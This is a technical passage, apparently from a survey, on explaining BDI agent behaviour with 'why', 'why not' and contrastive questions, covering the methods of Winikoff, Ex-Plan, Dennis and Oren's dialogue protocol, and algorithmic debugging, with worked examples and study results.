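"Choice" here includes the selection of a plan and any point where the semantics has one rule for success and another for failure. The agent reached `pickUp` at step 17 only because `gotoBlock(b2)` succeeded at step 16. Given the agent's beliefs, `gotoBlock(b2)` could not have failed. But the semantics also has a rule for failed actions, so Winikoff treats step 16 as a point where the run could have gone differently.

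The principle also gives a standard for judging explanation methods. Winikoff calls a method complete for a given type of question if it can produce every possible explanation, that is, every earlier point where a different choice would have affected the answer. The Whyline has no such standard, because Ko and Myers defined its answers by the algorithm that computes them, without separately specifying what the algorithm should find.

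A full list of explanations would be too long to be useful, since each action depends on many earlier choices. Winikoff's method therefore gives only the nearest choice point and lets the programmer ask "why?" again about any part of the answer. He compares this to a conversation with a young child. The questions eventually lead back to the run's initial goal, and the answer there is that the programmer specified it.

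The programmer can ask why the agent did a step or why it believed a condition at a given point in the run. An answer consists of facts about earlier points, joined by "and" or "or". Examples of such facts are that the agent did step S at point N, that condition C held at N, that C held at every point up to N, or that no plan was applicable at N. Some questions need no such facts. The answer is ⊥ if the question is mistaken, for example because the agent never did the step, and ⊤ if the outcome was inevitable. Ko and Myers had found similar cases among Alice programmers, who sometimes asked why something had not happened when it had, or when the program could never have done it.

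### Why the agent did a step

Suppose that step S is in the body of plan π, after the steps S₁ to Sₖ, and that the agent posted the event !t at point N₀. In slightly simplified notation, Winikoff's answer to "why did you do S at N?" is:

```
why(S, N) =  posted(!t, N0)
             ∧ why_selected(π, N0)
             ∧ why_succeeded(S1) ∧ ... ∧ why_succeeded(Sk)

where π is   +!t : G <- S1; ... ; Sk; S; ...
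```

The agent did S because it posted the event, the interpreter selected plan π to handle that event, and every step before S in π succeeded. For example, the agent picked up b3 at step 14 because it had posted `deliver`, the interpreter had selected *fetch* for b3, and the agent had reached the block.

The formula follows from tracing the possible runs forward from the event. If the agent had not posted the event, π would not have started. The interpreter could also have selected a different plan. Once π had started, a failure in any step before S would have cancelled the rest of the plan. The formula has one term for each of these points.

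No term in the formula requires S itself to succeed, so the formula also explains failed attempts. At step 17, for example, the agent tried to pick up b2 while the precondition of `pickUp` was false. An explanation that cites a true precondition, as Hindriks's does, could not cover this step.

In the simplest case, the interpreter selected π because π's context condition G was true at N₀ and the context conditions of all the relevant plans listed before π were false. This assumes the default rule, which is to take the first applicable plan in program order. If a programmer supplies a different selection function, plan order no longer explains the choice, and the definition would have to change.

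### Success, failure and backup plans

The formula refers to the success of earlier steps, so Winikoff also has to define why a step succeeds or fails. The definitions follow the rules of the semantics:

| Part of the program | Why it succeeded | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| +b or −b | ⊤, since a belief change always succeeds | ⊥, since it cannot fail |
| ?c | c was true | c was false |
| Action A | A's precondition was true | A's precondition was false |
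| Sequence S₁; S₂ | S₁ and S₂ both succeeded, with the reasons for each | S₁ failed, or S₁ succeeded and S₂ failed |
| Plan body P with backups Δ | P succeeded, or P failed and a backup succeeded | P and all the backups failed |
| Event !t | One of the plans succeeded, with the reasons for its selection and success | No plan was applicable, or every applicable plan failed |

The definitions refer to one another, so to explain why an event succeeded, the program examines the plan that handled it, the steps of that plan, and then any events those steps posted. It finds the reasons in the nested call terms of the trace. Before showing the result, it simplifies it by removing inevitable parts from an "and" and parts that did not happen from an "or".

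When an event fails because all its applicable plans failed, the answer explains why each plan failed, but not why the other plans were inapplicable. Winikoff notes that a programmer might want to know this too, and that the explanation would be easy to add.

Backup plans also complicate the reasons for selecting a plan. A plan may run because every plan before it was either inapplicable or failed. The full definition covers both cases:

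```
why_selected(π, N) =  G held at N
    ∧ for each relevant plan πi listed before π:
          if πi was not applicable:   Gi did not hold at N
          if πi was applicable:       why_failed(body of πi)
```

Step 18 of the Blocks World run, where the agent goes to the drop zone with b3, shows the second case. It is the first step of *carry*, so there are no preceding steps to explain. Applying the definitions gives:

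```
why(goto(dropzone), 18) =
      posted(!deliver, 15)
    ∧ holding(b3) & colour(b3,blue) & nextColour(blue)   at 15
    ∧ not nextColour(done)                               at 15
    ∧ not delivered(b2)                                  at 16
    ∧ the precondition of pickUp was false               at 17
```

The second line is the context condition of *carry*, and the third gives the reason *finish* was not applicable. The last two lines show how *fetch* failed. The agent could go to b2 because nobody had delivered it, but then could not pick it up. Step 18 looks sensible on its own, since the agent is holding a blue block and needs to deliver one. But the answer also includes the failed attempt, because the agent turned to *carry* only after *fetch* had failed. A programmer who asked about the drop zone could discover the problem without having noticed the failure at step 17.

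### Why the agent believed something

Many parts of these answers are conditions that the agent believed, so the programmer's next question is often why it believed them. Winikoff distinguishes three cases for "why did you believe C at N?". If C was true from the beginning of the run until N, that is the answer. If the agent did not believe C at N, the answer is ⊥. Otherwise, the program finds the step that made C true:

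```
why_believed(C, N) =  S happened at N1  ∧  C0 held at N1
```

Here N₁ is an earlier point at which C changed from false to true, and C must have stayed true from then until N. S is the step at N₁, and C₀ is the part of C that already had to be true for S to make all of C true.

If C is a single belief, there may be no remaining part. The agent believed at step 15 that b2 was blue because it had gone to room 2 at step 6 and seen the block there. Winikoff's environment specification treats perceptions as effects of actions, so the answer includes the action that led to the perception.

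Context conditions usually combine several beliefs. Suppose C is "p and q", and the agent already believed q when it added p. Adding p made C true, but would not have done so if q had been false. The answer therefore gives the addition of p as S and q as C₀. If C includes a negation, C₀ may require the absence of a belief. According to Winikoff, Hindriks's definition includes only the belief change, not C₀. Winikoff describes C₀ in words but omits a formal definition for lack of space.

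This answer is incomplete by Winikoff's own standard. C might have become false again if some step between N₁ and N had gone differently, so a complete answer would have to explain the outcome of every step in that interval. He deliberately leaves these explanations out because a programmer who asks why the agent believed C wants to know where C became true, and the extra material would make that harder to find.

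### Four questions about the second blue block

Winikoff demonstrates the definitions with a debugging session on the Blocks World run. The programmer notices that `pickUp` failed at step 17 and first asks why the agent did it.

The answer has four parts, which match the terms of the formula. The agent had posted `deliver` at step 15. The context condition of *fetch* was true for b2 at that point, because b2 was blue, blue was the next colour, and the agent was not holding b2. *Finish*, the only plan listed before *fetch*, was not applicable because the agent had not delivered all the colours. `gotoBlock(b2)` succeeded because b2 was still undelivered.

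The programmer sees nothing wrong with posting `deliver`, but the interpreter should not have selected *fetch*, because the agent had picked up b3 at step 14 and should have been taking it to the drop zone. The programmer asks why the agent did not do `goto(dropzone)` instead. The answer is ⊥, with a note that the agent did go there, but later. This means the program contains the right plan and the agent eventually used it. The programmer concludes that either the context condition of *fetch* or the order of the plans is wrong.

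The third question is why the agent believed the context condition of *fetch* at step 15. The condition became true at step 12, when the agent put down the yellow block and blue became the next colour. The rest of the condition already held, since the agent believed that b2 was blue and that it was not holding b2. The programmer checks these parts in turn. Putting down the yellow block was correct. The belief about b2's colour was also correct, because the agent had been to room 2.

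That leaves `not holding(b2)`, so the programmer asks why it was true at step 12. The answer is that it had been true since the run began. This seems odd, because the agent had picked up and put down two other blocks in the meantime. A condition meant to keep an agent from fetching a block while holding another should have changed each time. The programmer then sees that the condition mentions only the block that the agent is about to fetch. The corrected plan excludes holding any block, which the underscore represents:

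```
fetch     +!deliver : colour(B,C) & nextColour(C) & not holding(_)
             <- gotoBlock(B); pickUp; !deliver
```

The third answer was useful mainly because of C₀. Only the next colour changed in the context condition at step 12, and the agent's belief about it was correct. An answer that gave only this change would have omitted `not holding(b2)`, the condition in which the programmer found the fault.

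The answers located the faulty condition, but each described the program working as written. To recognize that the condition was wrong, the programmer had to know that it was supposed to cover every block.

Choosing a repair requires the same knowledge. Moving *carry* above *fetch* in the program would also have prevented the failure, because the interpreter would then have selected *carry* at step 15. But the program has another plan, *discard*, for an agent holding a block of the wrong colour, which can happen if another agent has just delivered the colour the first was carrying. If the agent already knew where to find a block of the new colour, the interpreter would still select *fetch* instead of *discard*, and `pickUp` would fail again. The recorded run contains no such situation, so it gives no reason to prefer one repair to the other. Ko and Myers similarly note, in discussing the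 Whyline, that a developer may want even a crash if it prevents a more serious failure, so the developer has to decide which behaviour should change.

The programmer's well-chosen questions also helped. The first answer had four parts, and the programmer could have asked about any of them. Asking why the agent posted `deliver` would have led back to *fetch* for b3, which ends with that step, and then to the earlier deliveries, all of which succeeded. The example shows that a short route to the fault exists, but not how often programmers would find it.

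### What remained open in 2017

Winikoff did not formally state or prove that his definitions were complete, and he listed both as future work. To be complete, the definition for beliefs would need the explanations of intervening steps that he left out.

Winikoff had not tested the method with users either. His prototype took typed queries, and he planned to build an interface and evaluate it. He expected substantial benefits because the Whyline had helped Alice and Java programmers, and because it is difficult to follow causes backwards through an agent program by hand. This is plausible, but the Whyline results may not carry over. In the Alice study, the menu of questions about visible output seemed to help most. Winikoff imagined a similar menu for steps in a trace, but selecting the right step may be harder than clicking on a line of the wrong colour.

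The definitions also did not cover agents that switch between intentions. Suppose a robot selects a plan for lifting rubble, then selects a plan for another intention, then lifts the rubble. The last plan selection before the lift is unrelated to the lift. Winikoff thought extending the definitions to such agents might be fairly simple for questions about beliefs, since his definition already allows a different intention to have made a condition true.

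*The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) provided such an extension for Gwendolen, another BDI language. Its recorder numbers each intention and includes that number in the entries for plan selections and actions. To explain an action, the program finds the most recent plan selection with the same intention number whose plan contains the action. It then gives the plan's context condition and the event the plan handled as the reasons for that selection. Gwendolen plans can respond to new beliefs as well as new goals, so the method also covers a type of plan that Winikoff had left for later. If a belief came from perception, the explanation ends there, whereas Winikoff's would continue to the action that led to the perception.

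The Gwendolen explanations include fewer choice points than Winikoff's. They omit the success of earlier steps in a plan, because Koeman and colleagues thought users would not generally consider this part of an explanation. The reasons for selecting a plan also leave out the plans listed before it. An explanation of step 18 in this style would include the blue block the agent was holding, but not the failed attempt to pick up another one. The answers are shorter for users, but a programmer looking for that fault would lose a useful clue.

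Koeman and colleagues did not formally evaluate their prototype. They showed sample explanations to the developers of an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The developers said the explanations would be useful to the aircraft's operators, but the operators had not yet tried them. The prototype answered only "why?" questions, and the researchers left "why not?" questions for later work.

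## Answering "why not?" and "why this rather than that?"

A tool can explain an agent's action by starting from its entry in the trace and working backwards, but an action the agent never took has no entry. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnosing Missing Events in Distributed Systems with Negative Provenance*, describe the same difficulty in computer networks. In their example, a web server stops receiving requests. While requests were arriving, an administrator could have traced any of them back through the switches that forwarded it, but once they stop, there is nothing to trace. The requests stopped because a forwarding rule for another kind of traffic also matches web requests, so a switch never passes them to the central controller, which would have installed the correct rule.

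An explanation of something that happened follows one chain of events. Explaining why something did not happen means considering every chain that could have produced it and finding out why none did. Comparing the system before and after the requests stopped would not help much, because a busy network changes in many unrelated ways at once. Such questions are common. Wu and colleagues read two months of posts on three networking mailing lists and found 94 about diagnosing a problem. In 67 of them, the first symptom was that something had failed to happen. Discussions of these problems were longer and more often ended without a clear cause.

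An agent program makes the search easier, because every action the agent can choose appears in the body of some plan.

### Why the agent did not do a step

Winikoff's 2017 debugging method includes a definition for "why did you not do S?". The programmer selects a step that the agent did at point N and asks why it did not do S instead. The interpreter usually settled this earlier, when it chose a plan. The tool therefore finds the event !t that led to the step at N, and then looks for a plan π that handles the same event and contains S. In simplified notation, the answer is:

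```
why_not(S, N) =  posted(!t, N0)  ∧
      G did not hold at N0         if π was not applicable
      why_failed(body of π)        if π failed before reaching S
      why_succeeded(body of πj)    if an earlier plan πj succeeded

where π is   +!t : G <- ...; S; ...
```

Suppose the ticket-booking agent has three plans, listed in this order: use the venue's website, call the venue, and walk to the box office. Its owner sees it walking and asks why it didn't call. One possible answer is that the phone was busy when the goal came up, so the calling plan was not applicable. Another is that the agent started the calling plan but couldn't find the number. If the owner instead sees the agent using the website and asks the same question, the answer may be that the website plan succeeded, so the agent never needed to call. That answer explains why the website plan worked, but not why the programmer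 put it first.

If several plans contain S, the tool explains each one and joins the explanations with "or". It considers only plans that contain S directly, not plans that post a subgoal whose own plan contains S. According to Winikoff, Hindriks's version for GOAL examines only the rules available at the moment in question, not earlier choices.

The answer is ⊥ if the agent did S at all, even later, as with the programmer's question about the drop zone in the Blocks World session. The programmer may have wanted to know why the agent did not go there sooner, but the definition does not cover that question.

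### Why the agent did not believe something

Winikoff reports a proposal by Hindriks for questions about missing beliefs. In these languages, `not C` holds whenever the agent cannot derive C, so "Why did you not believe C?" should mean the same as "Why did you believe not-C?", which the existing definition for beliefs already covers.

This works if the agent once believed C and then stopped, because the answer is the step that removed the belief. But suppose the booking agent has never had tickets, and its owner asks why it doesn't believe that it has them. The answer to "why did you believe you had no tickets?" is that this had been true since the run began. The owner wants to know why the agent never did anything to change it. Winikoff therefore adds a second group of possible answers:

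```
why_not_believed(C, N) =
      why_believed(not C, N)
    ∨ why_not(S, N')    for each step S in the plan library that
                        contributes to C, and each point N' before N
```

A step contributes to C if it adds the belief C or is an action with C among its effects. If C is negative, a step that deletes the corresponding belief contributes to it. A step that supplies only one part of a combined condition also counts. For the missing tickets, the extra answers would include why the agent did not complete a booking by phone.

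Winikoff calls these answers speculative. Nothing in the run shows that any particular step should have happened, so the tool must consider every step that could have helped, at every earlier point. If three steps could have produced the belief and the programmer asks about the thousandth point in the run, there are almost 3,000 combinations of step and time, most of them unrelated to what the programmer expected. He suggests showing the extra answers only when the programmer asks for them, or when C has never been true.

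### Ex-Plan: comparing two plans

A person who names both the fact and the foil gives the explainer more to work with. Ex-Plan, the tool by Davies and Esfandiari, takes an event E from an AgentSpeak log and a foil F, such as an action the user expected. It then works in four stages:

1. It finds the real plan, πR, which produced E. If the log does not link the event to a plan, Ex-Plan searches backwards for the latest plan selection in the same intention.
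2. It searches the plan library for plans that contain F. If there are several, it takes the one whose preconditions are most similar to those of πR. This is the foil plan, πF.
3. It removes the preconditions of πR from those of πF.
4. For each condition that remains, it finds the last event before the selection of πR that made the condition false.

The preconditions of a plan are its trigger and the separate parts of its context condition:

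```
Pre(π) = { trigger(π) } ∪ context(π)
Δ      = Pre(πF) \ Pre(πR)
```

The subtraction makes sense because the interpreter selected πR, so all of πR's preconditions held. If an unmet precondition ruled out πF, it must be one that πR does not share.

In the household robot example, the owner asks why the robot ordered beer rather than getting one from the fridge. The two plans are:

```
get     +!has(owner,beer) : not has(beer) & available(beer,fridge) & at(fridge)
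           <- open(fridge); get(beer); !has(owner,beer)
order   +!has(owner,beer) : at(fridge) & not available(beer,fridge)
           <- order(beer,5)
```

The plans share their trigger and the condition `at(fridge)`. Davies and Esfandiari name `available(beer,fridge)` as the only condition left after the subtraction. By their own listing, however, there are two:

```
Δ = { not has(beer), available(beer,fridge) }
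```

The fourth stage removes the extra condition, `not has(beer)`. This condition becomes false only if the robot comes to believe that it has a beer, which had not happened, so the search finds no event and the condition does not appear in the answer. This is correct because the condition was true and did not prevent anything. For `available(beer,fridge)`, the search finds the removal of that belief in the eighth reasoning cycle. The answer is therefore that the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge, the interpreter selected *order*, and the robot placed the order.

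Ex-Plan can optionally extend the chain backwards by searching for a plan that caused the change in belief. The robot has a plan that removes this belief when the stock of beer falls to zero. But the log shows that the interpreter selected that plan in the ninth cycle, when the belief was already gone. The robot had dropped the belief because of what it perceived at the fridge.

The event search cannot explain a condition that was false from the start. Suppose the owner asks why the robot ordered beer rather than delivering one. The delivery plan requires `has(beer)`, which was false throughout the run. No event made it false, so Ex-Plan has nothing to report, although "I had no beer" is the obvious answer. The search also returns nothing for `not has(beer)`, which was true throughout, so its output doesn't distinguish a condition that always held from one that never did. A tool could tell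 them apart by reconstructing the belief base at the moment of selection and checking each condition against it. It could then report that a condition had been false since the run began, as Winikoff's answers do.

### Choosing the foil plan

Davies and Esfandiari suggest measuring the similarity of two plans by dividing the number of preconditions they share by the number that appear in either. In the Blocks World program, for example, the programmer might ask why the agent went to the second blue block at step 16 rather than to the drop zone. The agent's real plan is *fetch*, but *carry* and *explore* both contain a `goto` step that matches the foil. *Carry* and *fetch* share three of the five preconditions that appear in either, so their similarity is 3/5. *Explore* and *fetch* share only the trigger, so their similarity is 1/6. Ex-Plan would therefore choose *carry*, which is the plan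 the programmer has in mind.

The plans' preconditions would not explain the choice. The only precondition of *carry* that *fetch* lacks is `holding(B)`, and the agent was already holding a blue block, so both plans were applicable. The interpreter took *fetch* because it came first. The developers acknowledge that in such cases a log needs to record why the interpreter selected a plan.

Selecting the foil plan by similarity can also produce the wrong plan, because Ex-Plan does not check whether the foil could have handled the event that πR handled, or whether the two belong to the same larger goal. If the agent ruled out the foil much earlier, when it chose between two broader plans, comparing the final plans may miss that decision. The method also works only for foil plans that were not applicable. If the booking agent tried to call, failed to find the number and then walked to the box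 office, the calling plan's preconditions might all have been true. An explanation under Winikoff's definition would include the failed search for the number, but Ex-Plan would have no false precondition to report.

### Three test scenarios

Davies and Esfandiari tested Ex-Plan on three small programs, using an interpreter they built to run AgentSpeak with scripted perceptions:

| Agent | Fact | Foil | Events that Ex-Plan found |
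|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | It orders beer | It gets beer from the fridge | It stops believing there is beer in the fridge |
| Cleaning robot | It cleans the kitchen | It cleans the dining room | It learns of heavy foot traffic in the dining room, and stops believing that this room is next |
| Car | It turns left | It turns right | It stops believing that its route goes right |

The cleaning robot example shows that the method can handle two differing conditions at once. The answer for the car is less informative because it nearly repeats the question. The car changed its route because of a traffic report that appears earlier in the log, so the user would need the longer chain or another question to find it. In each scenario, the developers knew in advance which event should explain the surprising action. The tests show that Ex-Plan can recover a known answer, but not how it performs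 on an unexpected fault or whether users find its answers helpful.

Ex-Plan's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the log. In the worst case, it reads back through the log once to find the real plan and once for each condition in Δ, which usually has few members. It also searches the plan library for the foil. It never simulates a different run, which would take much longer. These estimates come from analysing the algorithm, not from measured running times.

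### Removing what fact and foil share

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, begins with a full explanation of an action and uses the foil to shorten it. The method works on a goal-plan tree, which shows the plans available for each goal and the subgoals and actions in each plan. His example is an agent that wants coffee:

```
get coffee (choose one)
 |- kitchen coffee   [a staff card is available]
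 |     get a staff card (choose one): own card, or a colleague's card
 |     go to the kitchen; get coffee
 |- office coffee    [Ann is in her office]
 |     go to the office; get a pod; get coffee
 |- shop coffee      [the agent has money]
       go to the shop; pay; get coffee
```

The agent has its own card and could also use a colleague's. It has money, but Ann is out. It takes its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation for taking the card has six factors. They include beliefs, a goal, and recorded preferences between options, called valuings. If the questioner asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two remain:

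| Factor in the full explanation | Kept? |
|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | No |
| It had its own card | Yes |
| A staff card was available | No |
| Ann was not in her office | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No |

Both ways of getting a card serve the goal of kitchen coffee, so this goal and its condition cannot explain the choice between them. The method removes the goal and its condition, along with the choices made higher in the tree. It keeps the choice where the paths to the fact and the foil separate, and what lies below that choice on the path to the fact. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about an action found the earlier ones unsurprising.

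How much this shortens an explanation depends on the foil. If the questioner asks why the agent took its card instead of going to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree, and all six factors remain under Winikoff's definitions. They include Ann's absence and the preference between cards, although neither helps to explain why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop. All six also remain if the questioner gives no foil, because the method then keeps any factor that matters for at least one valid foil, and all six matter when the foil is going to the shop.

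To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations typically are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant, even as the full ones grew longer. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

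The two contrastive methods often pick out the same condition. For the household robot, Davies and Esfandiari calculate that the goal-plan tree method would leave only the belief that no beer was available. Ex-Plan adds the event that changed this belief. The tree method has an advantage when the agent could have taken either action, because its explanation can include a preference, provided the agent's preferences can be read from its choices.

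### Do people benefit from contrastive explanations?

Winikoff also tested the explanations in an online survey of 161 people. The analysis excluded 12 who failed both attention checks, 18 who failed one and 27 who gave inconsistent answers to questions about trust. The remaining 104 were in three groups of about 35, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none.

Participants read about a robot making pancakes and about drones helping with a search-and-rescue operation, with three scenarios for each system. Software produced the explanations from goal-plan trees, and a person put them into English. After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and answered whether it had done what it should. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and how well they understood the decision. After the third scenario for each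 system, all participants answered a longer set of questions about trust. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and chose between them.

The results varied between scenarios. The table includes only statistically significant differences:

| What the system did | Preferred explanation | Confidence that it acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
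| Mixed the ingredients by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Flew to a charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Gave supplies to a responder | No difference | No difference |
| Flew to a depot | No difference | No difference |

The foil may explain some of the preferences. When the robot flipped the pancake, the contrastive explanation was only that it had a spatula. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, so the method removed the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff points out that someone who had not thought of throwing the pancake would find this answer odd. Similarly, in the charging example, a drone with a low battery had agreed to guide a responder but flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it could not charge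 yet because it was not at the station. Most people would probably wonder why the drone was not guiding the responder. The low battery answers that question, but it appeared only in the full explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil.

People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drones (p = 0.04). The two medians for full explanations are swapped elsewhere in the paper, but contrastive explanations score higher either way. An apparent mistake in the full explanations may have contributed to the difference for the drones. In two scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation referred to guiding the responder instead. The contrastive explanations did not contain this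 mistake.

The other comparisons gave less support to contrastive explanations. Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any scenario. Participants reported better understanding in only one, where the robot mixed the ingredients by hand (p = 0.04). With six separate tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about one in four. Trust in a system also correlated with trust in technology in general (0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drones).

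Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people given a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none (p = 0.01 for each). Yet these were the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation when they saw both kinds. In the discussion, Winikoff describes full explanations as having reduced trust, but only the difference in confidence was significant.

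Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complicated may lower people's trust and confidence. The survey did not vary length separately from content, so it cannot confirm this. He treats both systems as trustworthy, so people with lower confidence were judging the systems' behaviour less accurately. Lower confidence would have been the better response if a system had made a mistake, but the survey did not test whether explanations help people notice mistakes.

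## Finding the step where expectation and run differ

The foil in a "why not?" question is one event that the questioner expected. Someone who knows an agent program usually expects much more, such as which plan the agent will choose, what it will believe by then and what each subgoal will have achieved. A tool can search the trace for a point where it differs from these expectations. Louise Dennis and Nir Oren designed a dialogue in which a person and an agent exchange claims about the run until they reach such a point. In algorithmic debugging, a much older technique, the tool presents intermediate results and the programmer marks each one as right or wrong.

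### SimpleBDI

Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, define the dialogue for SimpleBDI, a language that they made as small as possible. A longer journal version, *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (2022), keeps the design but changes how the language orders plans. Each plan has a guard, a list of belief updates and at most one action. The guard works like a context condition. SimpleBDI has no triggers or subgoals, so programmers represent goals as ordinary beliefs that plans add and remove. The main example is a rover that drives to a waypoint, continues to a second location and drills for a sample:

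```
take_sample
   -> -take_sample, +goal_at_location
goal_at_location, at_start, safe_terrain
   -> +at_waypoint, -at_start, do(move1)
goal_at_location, at_waypoint, safe_terrain
   -> +at_location, -at_waypoint, -goal_at_location,
      +goal_take_sample, do(move2)
at_location, goal_take_sample
   -> -goal_take_sample, do(drill)
```

Everything from outside the agent arrives through an input trace, a list of events that each add or remove beliefs. The interpreter starts with no beliefs. In each cycle, it takes the next event and updates the beliefs, selects a plan whose guard holds, then applies that plan's belief updates and performs its action. If no guard holds, it does nothing else in that cycle. The run ends when the input trace runs out.

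When several guards hold, the interpreter takes the plan with the highest priority. In the 2021 version the plans form a strict list, so the program and the input trace together determine the whole run. The 2022 version allows plans to have equal priority, and the interpreter chooses between them at random.

Dennis and Oren argue that most programs in richer languages, such as Jason, could be translated into SimpleBDI. For example, a plan with two actions becomes two plans, and the first adds a placeholder belief that the second requires. An explanation of the second action would then refer to a belief that no programmer wrote. They acknowledge that making such dialogues meaningful to users would take considerable work.

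### A dialogue between two traces

Each participant has a complete trace of its own, which it takes to be correct. Formally, a participant is a triple ⟨M, O, Ō⟩. M is its own trace, O is what it has learned about the other participant's trace, and Ō contains what the other has ruled out. O and Ō start empty and fill up as the other participant makes claims. A disagreement about beliefs at time T, for instance, exists if

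```
beliefs(O, T) ⊈ beliefs(M, T)    or    beliefs(Ō, T) ∩ beliefs(M, T) ≠ ∅
```

In words, the other participant has claimed a belief that M lacks, or denied one that M contains. Similar tests cover plans, their order, percepts (the events in the input trace) and actions. A dialogue opens with a question about why an action did or did not happen, and the rules limit each reply:

| Previous move | Permitted replies |
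|---|---|
| Why did action A not happen? | It did; or, why should it have happened? |
| Why did A happen? | It did not; or, the plan that produced it |
| Plan π ran | Accept this; ask why; name a different plan; reply that π is not in one's library; or, once both sides have named a plan, claim precedence for one's own |
| Why did π run? | The beliefs in its guard, and how long each had held |
| Belief b held | Accept this; ask why; or reply that b did not hold |
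| Belief b did not hold | Accept this or ask why |
| Why did b hold, or not hold? | The percept or plan that changed it |

In one example, the rover reaches the waypoint but stays there. The human asks why it did not do `move2` at time 17. The action is not in the rover's trace, so the rover asks why it should have happened. The human names the third plan in the program, and the rover asks why that plan would have run. The human then goes through the conditions in the plan's guard. The rover agrees that it had been at the waypoint since time 14 and had had the goal of reaching the location since time 11. The human finally claims that the terrain had been safe since time 6, and the rover replies that it stopped believing this at time 15. When the human asks why, the rover answers that it perceived the change at that time. The dialogue ends there because a percept comes from outside the program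 and has no further explanation within it.

The human's expectation was reasonable but relied on an outdated belief about the terrain. Winikoff's "why not?" definition would also have identified the false condition, after a search of the plan library for a plan containing `move2`. In the dialogue, the human supplies the plan, which can reveal a disagreement about the library itself. If the human had named a plan the rover did not have, the rover would have said so and the dialogue would have ended.

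In a second example, an inspection robot checks some barrels when the human expected it to check a wall. The human and the robot each name the plan they think ran, and the human claims the wall plan has precedence. The two plans have equal priority in the robot's library, so the robot can now identify the disagreement. The dialogue has no move for telling the human about it, although Dennis and Oren say one would be easy to add.

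Equal priority can also produce a false disagreement. Suppose both sides rank the plans equally, but the random choice between them came out differently in their traces. The dialogue can still end with a claim of precedence, because the rules allow that claim for a plan of equal or higher priority. The listener then records that the other side strictly prefers its plan, although neither library contains such a preference.

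### What Dennis and Oren prove

Every dialogue ends if the plan library and the guards are finite. An open question always has a legal reply, and participants cannot repeat a move. Each line of questioning either closes or moves to an earlier time, and none can go back past time 0. The maximum length of a dialogue is polynomial in the size of the plan library and the guards.

Dennis and Oren also prove that if the two traces contain different actions at some time, some dialogue ends with a missing plan, a claim of precedence or a percept. Their proof works backwards from the actions. A SimpleBDI plan has only one action, so different actions come from different plans. If the libraries and priorities match, a guard must have held in one trace but not in the other, so the beliefs differed. Beliefs change only through percepts and earlier plans, and the same argument applies to any difference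 in an earlier plan.

This guarantees that a suitable dialogue exists, but some dialogues stop too soon. If the human had asked why the rover did `move2`, the rover could have replied that it had not, and the dialogue would have ended without mentioning the terrain. Others include long digressions, because the rules let participants question beliefs on which they agree. Dennis and Oren generated a large number of dialogues and chose examples that made intuitive sense. The journal version adds a strategy in which participants ask "why?" only about claims that contradict their own trace, and do so whenever they can. Even then, a dialogue may reveal only one of several disagreements. The human then has to correct their trace and start again, and the method does not cover how to correct it.

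In the implementation, the "human" is a second program that receives different percepts. Dennis and Oren have not tested the dialogue with people, and their proofs assume that both participants apply the rules of SimpleBDI without error. A person might forget a belief or overlook a plan that should have run. The closest evidence from users concerns other software. In *Explainable Reasoning for Rule based AI*, Xu, Collenette and colleagues propose dialogues for rule-based systems because logs are often too large and complex for users to understand. In an evaluation reported by Xu (2022), 83.3 per cent of participants preferred a dialogue to a tree-shaped explanation, and 75 per cent (18 people, which implies 24 participants) found the dialogue easy to understand. These results concern preference and ease of use, so they do not show that people found their own mistakes more often.

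### Algorithmic debugging

*Algorithmic Program Diagnosis* (Shapiro, 1982) introduced algorithmic debugging for logic programs. The debugger builds a tree of the computation, with a wrong result at the root and, below each result, the smaller results that went into it. It then picks results from the tree, and the programmer says whether each is what they expected. Correct code can produce a wrong result if it receives wrong results from below, so the debugger looks for a wrong result computed entirely from correct ones.

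For logic programs, there is a formal version of this condition in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Let I be the set of facts that should be true according to the programmer. A step that derives H from B₁ to Bₖ is faulty if

```
B1 ∈ I, ..., Bk ∈ I    but    H ∉ I
```

Caballero, Riesco and Silva (2017), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, print a program that sorts a list by taking the first number, splitting the rest into smaller and larger numbers, sorting each group and joining the results. One of its rules puts a number in the "larger" group without comparing it with anything. When the program sorts the list [2,1], the top of the tree looks like this:

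```
sort [2,1]  =  [2,1]                                   wrong
 |- split [1] around 2  =  smaller [], larger [1]      wrong
 |     split [] around 2  =  smaller [], larger []     right
 |- sort []  =  []                                     right
 |- sort [1]  =  [1]                                   right
 |- join [], 2 and [1]  =  [2,1]                       right
```

The split of [1] is wrong, but the only result below it is right, so the debugger reports the rule that produced the split. The programmer only needs to know that 1 is smaller than 2 and does not have to read the code first.

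A finite tree with a wrong result at its root always contains such a step, because moving down from one wrong result to another must eventually end at one with no wrong parts. Caballero and colleagues point out that showing the code at that step is at fault requires a separate argument, which depends on the programming language.

### Checking an agent's goals

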